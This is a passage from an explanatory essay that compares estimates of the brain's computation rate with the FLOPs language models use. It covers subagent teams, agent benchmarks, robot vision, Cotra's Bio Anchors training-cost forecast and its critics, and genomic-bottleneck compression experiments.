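After about 60,000 tokens, attending to earlier tokens takes as much arithmetic as applying the parameters. After a million, attention takes 16 times as much arithmetic as the parameters, and the model needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10¹³. Many real models avoid some of this computation by limiting attention in most layers to recent tokens.

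Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand subagents running at once would use about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 200 times the central estimate for one brain. But they would also do far more work per second than one person, so for teams it is better to compare the total FLOPs used for the whole job than FLOP/s.

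At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in an eight-hour day. Nesov's model uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per token, so it could process about 11 million tokens with the same computation. If it can do a day's work in fewer tokens, including those it reads, it uses less computation than the person on this estimate. One copy would take nearly two days to write 11 million tokens, but a thousand copies would take under three minutes. A large team of copies can therefore easily use more computation than the brain if much of its work is duplicated or discarded.

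Uncertainty about the brain's computation rate matters more than any of these details. A day of brain computation equals what a language model uses for about 110,000 tokens if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and for over a billion tokens if it runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes each. If Astra were as large as Nesov's model and wrote 75 tokens a second throughout, one task would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, plus whatever it needs to read the screen. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that many in about eight minutes. On those assumptions, the model uses less computation than a person on any task that takes the person longer than eight minutes.

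The total computation worldwide also looks modest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates global demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, but warns that nobody knows the average size of the models behind it. If the average were 10¹¹ active parameters, meeting this demand would take 4 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the equivalent of 40,000 to 800,000 brains at the central estimate.

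### What success and failure tell us

The number of FLOPs a machine uses to do a task is an upper bound on the number the task requires, however the brain does it. Even if simulating a brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, a model that drafts a good contract at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would show that drafting contracts requires no more than that.

How much this tells us about the brain depends on how much of a person's work machines can do, and that has changed quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. For those 41.3% of projects, whatever the model used was enough. (An exact bound would need the model's size and a count of every token, including those of subagents and abandoned attempts, and Anthropic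 gives neither.)

The other 58.7% of projects don't necessarily need more FLOP/s. Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored only 17.9%. The new version costs a fifth less per token, so it probably doesn't do much more arithmetic per token. Prices aren't a reliable guide to computation, and the new model may write more tokens per project. Still, the most likely explanation is that most of the gain came from better training, which can make a network more capable without increasing the number of FLOPs it performs. If so, Fable 5.1 had enough computing power for many of the projects it failed.

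A machine's success at a task can lower the estimate of how much computation the task needs, but a machine's failure can't raise it. To argue that a task needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, you would have to show that no program could do it with less, and nobody knows how to show that for anything as complicated as cooking a meal.

### Tasks with a body

Most of the work that language models do well arrives as text, which is cheap to take in. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about eight tokens a second. Video is another matter. Suppose a robot's camera sends ten pictures a second and the model turns each into 1,000 tokens. Nesov's model would then need

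10,000 tokens per second × 2.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

just to watch. That is about 26 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire brain, which handles touch, balance and movement as well. The model would also run out of room. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, and at this rate a million tokens is 100 seconds of video.

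The objection about the senses is strongest here, because a machine that feeds every part of every frame to a large model gives up the savings that the eye provides. But if the robot used 20 patches per picture, as the foveated robot described earlier did with a far smaller network, the same model would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half of the central estimate. An engineer could also have a small network process the camera feed and run the large model only when something needs thought.

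Models have also started to do better at physical tasks, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A simulated gripper doesn't slip or wear out the way a real one does, so a model that does well on this test may still drop real cups. Such failures could come from too little practice with real objects or too few touch sensors in the hand, and more FLOP/s wouldn't fix either.

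## Should the work of evolution and childhood be counted?

An animal inherits the plan of its retina, but an artificial network usually has to find its filters through training. An estimate such as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain covers only the computation needed to run a finished system. Finding the design takes separate computation that the builder does once, so it is measured as a total number of FLOPs instead of a rate.

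Finding a design and running it can take very different amounts of computation. Running the retina's centre-surround filter takes about 121 FLOPs per pixel for each image, however the design was found. The design is four numbers, the strengths and widths of two bell curves. Evolution found them by trial and error, the networks with an artificial optic nerve learned a similar filter, and Atick and Redlich derived the best filter mathematically. A programmer who has read their papers can type the numbers in.

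To compare how much computation a person and a machine use on a task, we can leave out the computation that went into designing them. But that computation matters for predicting when someone could build a machine as capable as a person. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that Moravec's predictions failed because he ignored training. Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed for training lies somewhere between that of a childhood and that of evolution.

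### The lifetime and evolution anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used brain estimates to work out design costs. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOPs it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report, usually known as Bio Anchors, gives six answers and weights them by how plausible she found them:

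| Anchor | Median training cost in FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while its owner grows up. Cotra assumes this takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

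10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

Cotra thought a machine would need about a thousand times as much. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 of these lifetimes. Babies also seem to be born with useful assumptions, such as that objects have edges, which a machine would have to learn or its designers would have to build in. And human technology tends to lag further behind nature in manufacture than in operation. Paul Christiano's brief survey found that artefacts use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra later raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford training runs at the low end of the range and hadn't produced such a model.

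The three anchors for brain-sized networks assume a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the central estimate for the brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model, with medians of 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. A larger model also needs more training data, so Cotra calculates that raising the model's FLOP/s tenfold raises its training compute about a hundredfold. An error in the brain estimate is therefore roughly squared, but adding the highest estimate for the retina, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, to the brain estimate would raise these three anchors by only about a fifth.

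For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and the computation each one did:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOPs

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. All human brains today together do about as much computation as all nematodes, but humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

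Cotra gives reasons to think that a machine could reach intelligence with less computation than evolution used. Food and space determined how many animals there were, so there could have been more than the search for intelligence required. Well-adapted animals also often died through bad luck, which made selection inefficient. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so by this estimate evolution used more than 10³¹ FLOPs per bit.

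On the other hand, the anchor leaves out the animals' environment. A rerun of evolution would have to simulate at least some of it, and nobody knows how much detail would be enough. Evolution might also have to be rerun more than once if human intelligence took unusual luck to evolve.

### A bound from sunlight

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects these criticisms and then tries to set an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy available to it. They build on Ege Erdil's estimate that about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year are available on Earth. Erdil converted this to FLOPs using Landauer's limit, adjusted for the inefficiency of real systems, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOPs over a billion years.

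Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body. They calculated how much food energy a person uses for each FLOP the brain performs, then applied that rate to the energy reaching Earth. This gave 1.67 × 10⁴⁰ FLOPs, which they round to 2 × 10⁴⁰, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They treat it as an upper bound because most sunlight never powers any computation, so the average joule reaching Earth probably supports less computation than the average joule a person eats. Using the brain's energy instead of the whole body's gave 6 × 10⁴⁰.

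These bounds are much lower than the method seems to imply. If a body uses 100 watts and its brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets 10¹³ FLOPs from each joule. Applied to all the energy in Erdil's estimate, that rate gives

4 × 10²⁴ joules per year × 10⁹ years × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule = 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOPs

That is about two million times their upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰. At the body's efficiency, the bound holds only if less than a millionth of that energy could have powered computation.

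The bound also depends on the brain count, which is used to convert joules to FLOPs, so it can't serve as an independent check on that count. A brain count ten times as high would raise the bound tenfold, to about 2 × 10⁴¹, above Cotra's figure. The bound also doesn't limit what a simulation of evolution would take, since, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Their best guess is about 2 × 10³⁷, a thousandth of their upper bound, so a factor of five between the two bounds means little.

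Ahuja and Schmidt, who published their work as an unpolished draft, are sceptical of the whole approach. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That equals about 20 childhoods by the lifetime anchor but only two seconds of evolution, and two seconds of worm evolution would not have produced anything like GPT-4.

### Fitting a brain into a genome

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. For example, colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

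The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares people with the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect takes 302², or about 90,000, bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome can hold only about ten times as much as the worm's, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold.

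Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring the brain, and calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. The retina suits such rules because it repeats the same circuits across its surface.

Repeating a pattern is easier than encoding a skill, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could produce a network that works before any training. They gave each neuron in a large network a label of binary digits. A much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They repeatedly trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and restarted the large network from the reproduced weights.

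| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour pictures | 1.4 million | 92× | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both tasks. Shuffling the weights for the digits task reduced accuracy to that level, so the small network had captured the wiring and not just the typical strength of a connection. A network that plays a video game scored almost as well as usual after about 3,500-fold compression, but a network that controls a simulated running animal could be compressed much less, with good results at 4.9-fold.

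These figures are well short of the compression Zador's argument requires, but they show that a short description can specify a useful skill. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks with feedback connections also performed equally well when a small network generated their weights.

Running the large network takes as much computation after compression as before, because the network has the same number of weights and does the same arithmetic with them. Finding the design still takes a lot of computation too, since the researchers had to train the large network to get the small one. A short answer can take an enormous search to find, like the factors of the 800-bit number mentioned earlier. The method also copies what a network learned during its lifetime into the genome, which biological evolution can't do directly.

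This is a problem for Cotra's genome anchor, which assumes a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. She doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model, or that existing training methods could search for one effectively.

### How much of the inheritance can a machine copy?

A machine's designers don't have to repeat the search if they can copy its result. The early stages of vision seem to be the easiest part to copy. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network trained on pictures of cats, aeroplanes and other things, then used it as the starting point for a network that reads house numbers. This worked as well as copying all the original weights, with 92 times fewer numbers transferred. When they copied only the first layer, the new network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training pictures with the compressed version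 and 4.8 with the original weights. Copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, because those layers were specific to the old task.

The retina is the first stage of vision, so its filters are probably useful for many tasks. The two shared layers of Baccus's model of the salamander retina contain about 80,000 weights, which fit in a file of only about 320 kilobytes. Someone had to record from real retinas and train the model, but copying the file takes almost no computation.

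Other parts of the inheritance are harder to copy because nobody knows how to write them down. Newborns can tell faces apart, for example, but we can't read the rule for this out of the genome, so a machine may have to learn something equivalent from data. Inheritance may also save only a limited amount of learning, since the compressed networks in the picture experiment started with higher accuracy but then learned no faster than ordinary ones.

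Machines have a different advantage, because they can copy what they learn as well as what they start with. At 10²⁴ FLOPs per childhood, raising 1,000 people takes 10²⁷ FLOPs. If training one model takes 10²⁷ FLOPs, as Cotra first estimated from the lifetime anchor, the model matches people in training compute per worker once 1,000 copies are each doing one person's work. Further copies need no more training, so the model's training compute per worker then falls below the 10²⁴ FLOPs that each person needs.

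### Why did the forecast come out too late?

Cotra combined her estimates with predictions of how quickly computing would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. This gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which now looks much too late.

In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander mainly blames the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%, a tripling. With growth in spending and hardware included, the forecast implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. These comparisons come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. When Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved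 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match an older network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, which Epoch AI summarizes as a halving every two to three years, partly because progress on a narrow benchmark might be unusually fast. If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed halves in under eight months. Alexander thinks the study was misleading because its benchmark had become easy and algorithms improve faster on hard problems. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

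One critic of the retrospective thinks this is too lenient toward Cotra. The critic argues that the method was unreliable from the start because it gave weight to an estimate that mostly counts computation by worms, and that averaging this estimate with others couldn't fix the problem. The critic also attributes much of the recent progress to models that do more computation before they answer, and counts this as an example of the new methods that Yudkowsky predicted would make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander agrees that the change matters but doesn't think it was big enough to explain the error.

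The critic has found a real gap in the forecast. Bio Anchors forecast only the cost of training, but a model can get better results from the same training by computing for longer, which makes it more expensive to run. The complaint about worms matters less, because Alexander says that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with medium tasks barely changes the forecast date.

Neither side traces the error to the brain count. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to the forecast's target at about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The brain count would have to be about 600 times too high to explain that ten-year difference by itself, even though the forecast squares any error in it. The correct figure would then be below 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is lower than Carlsmith's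 whole range. A tenfold error would have moved the date by less than four years, so the failed forecast is weak evidence about whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right.
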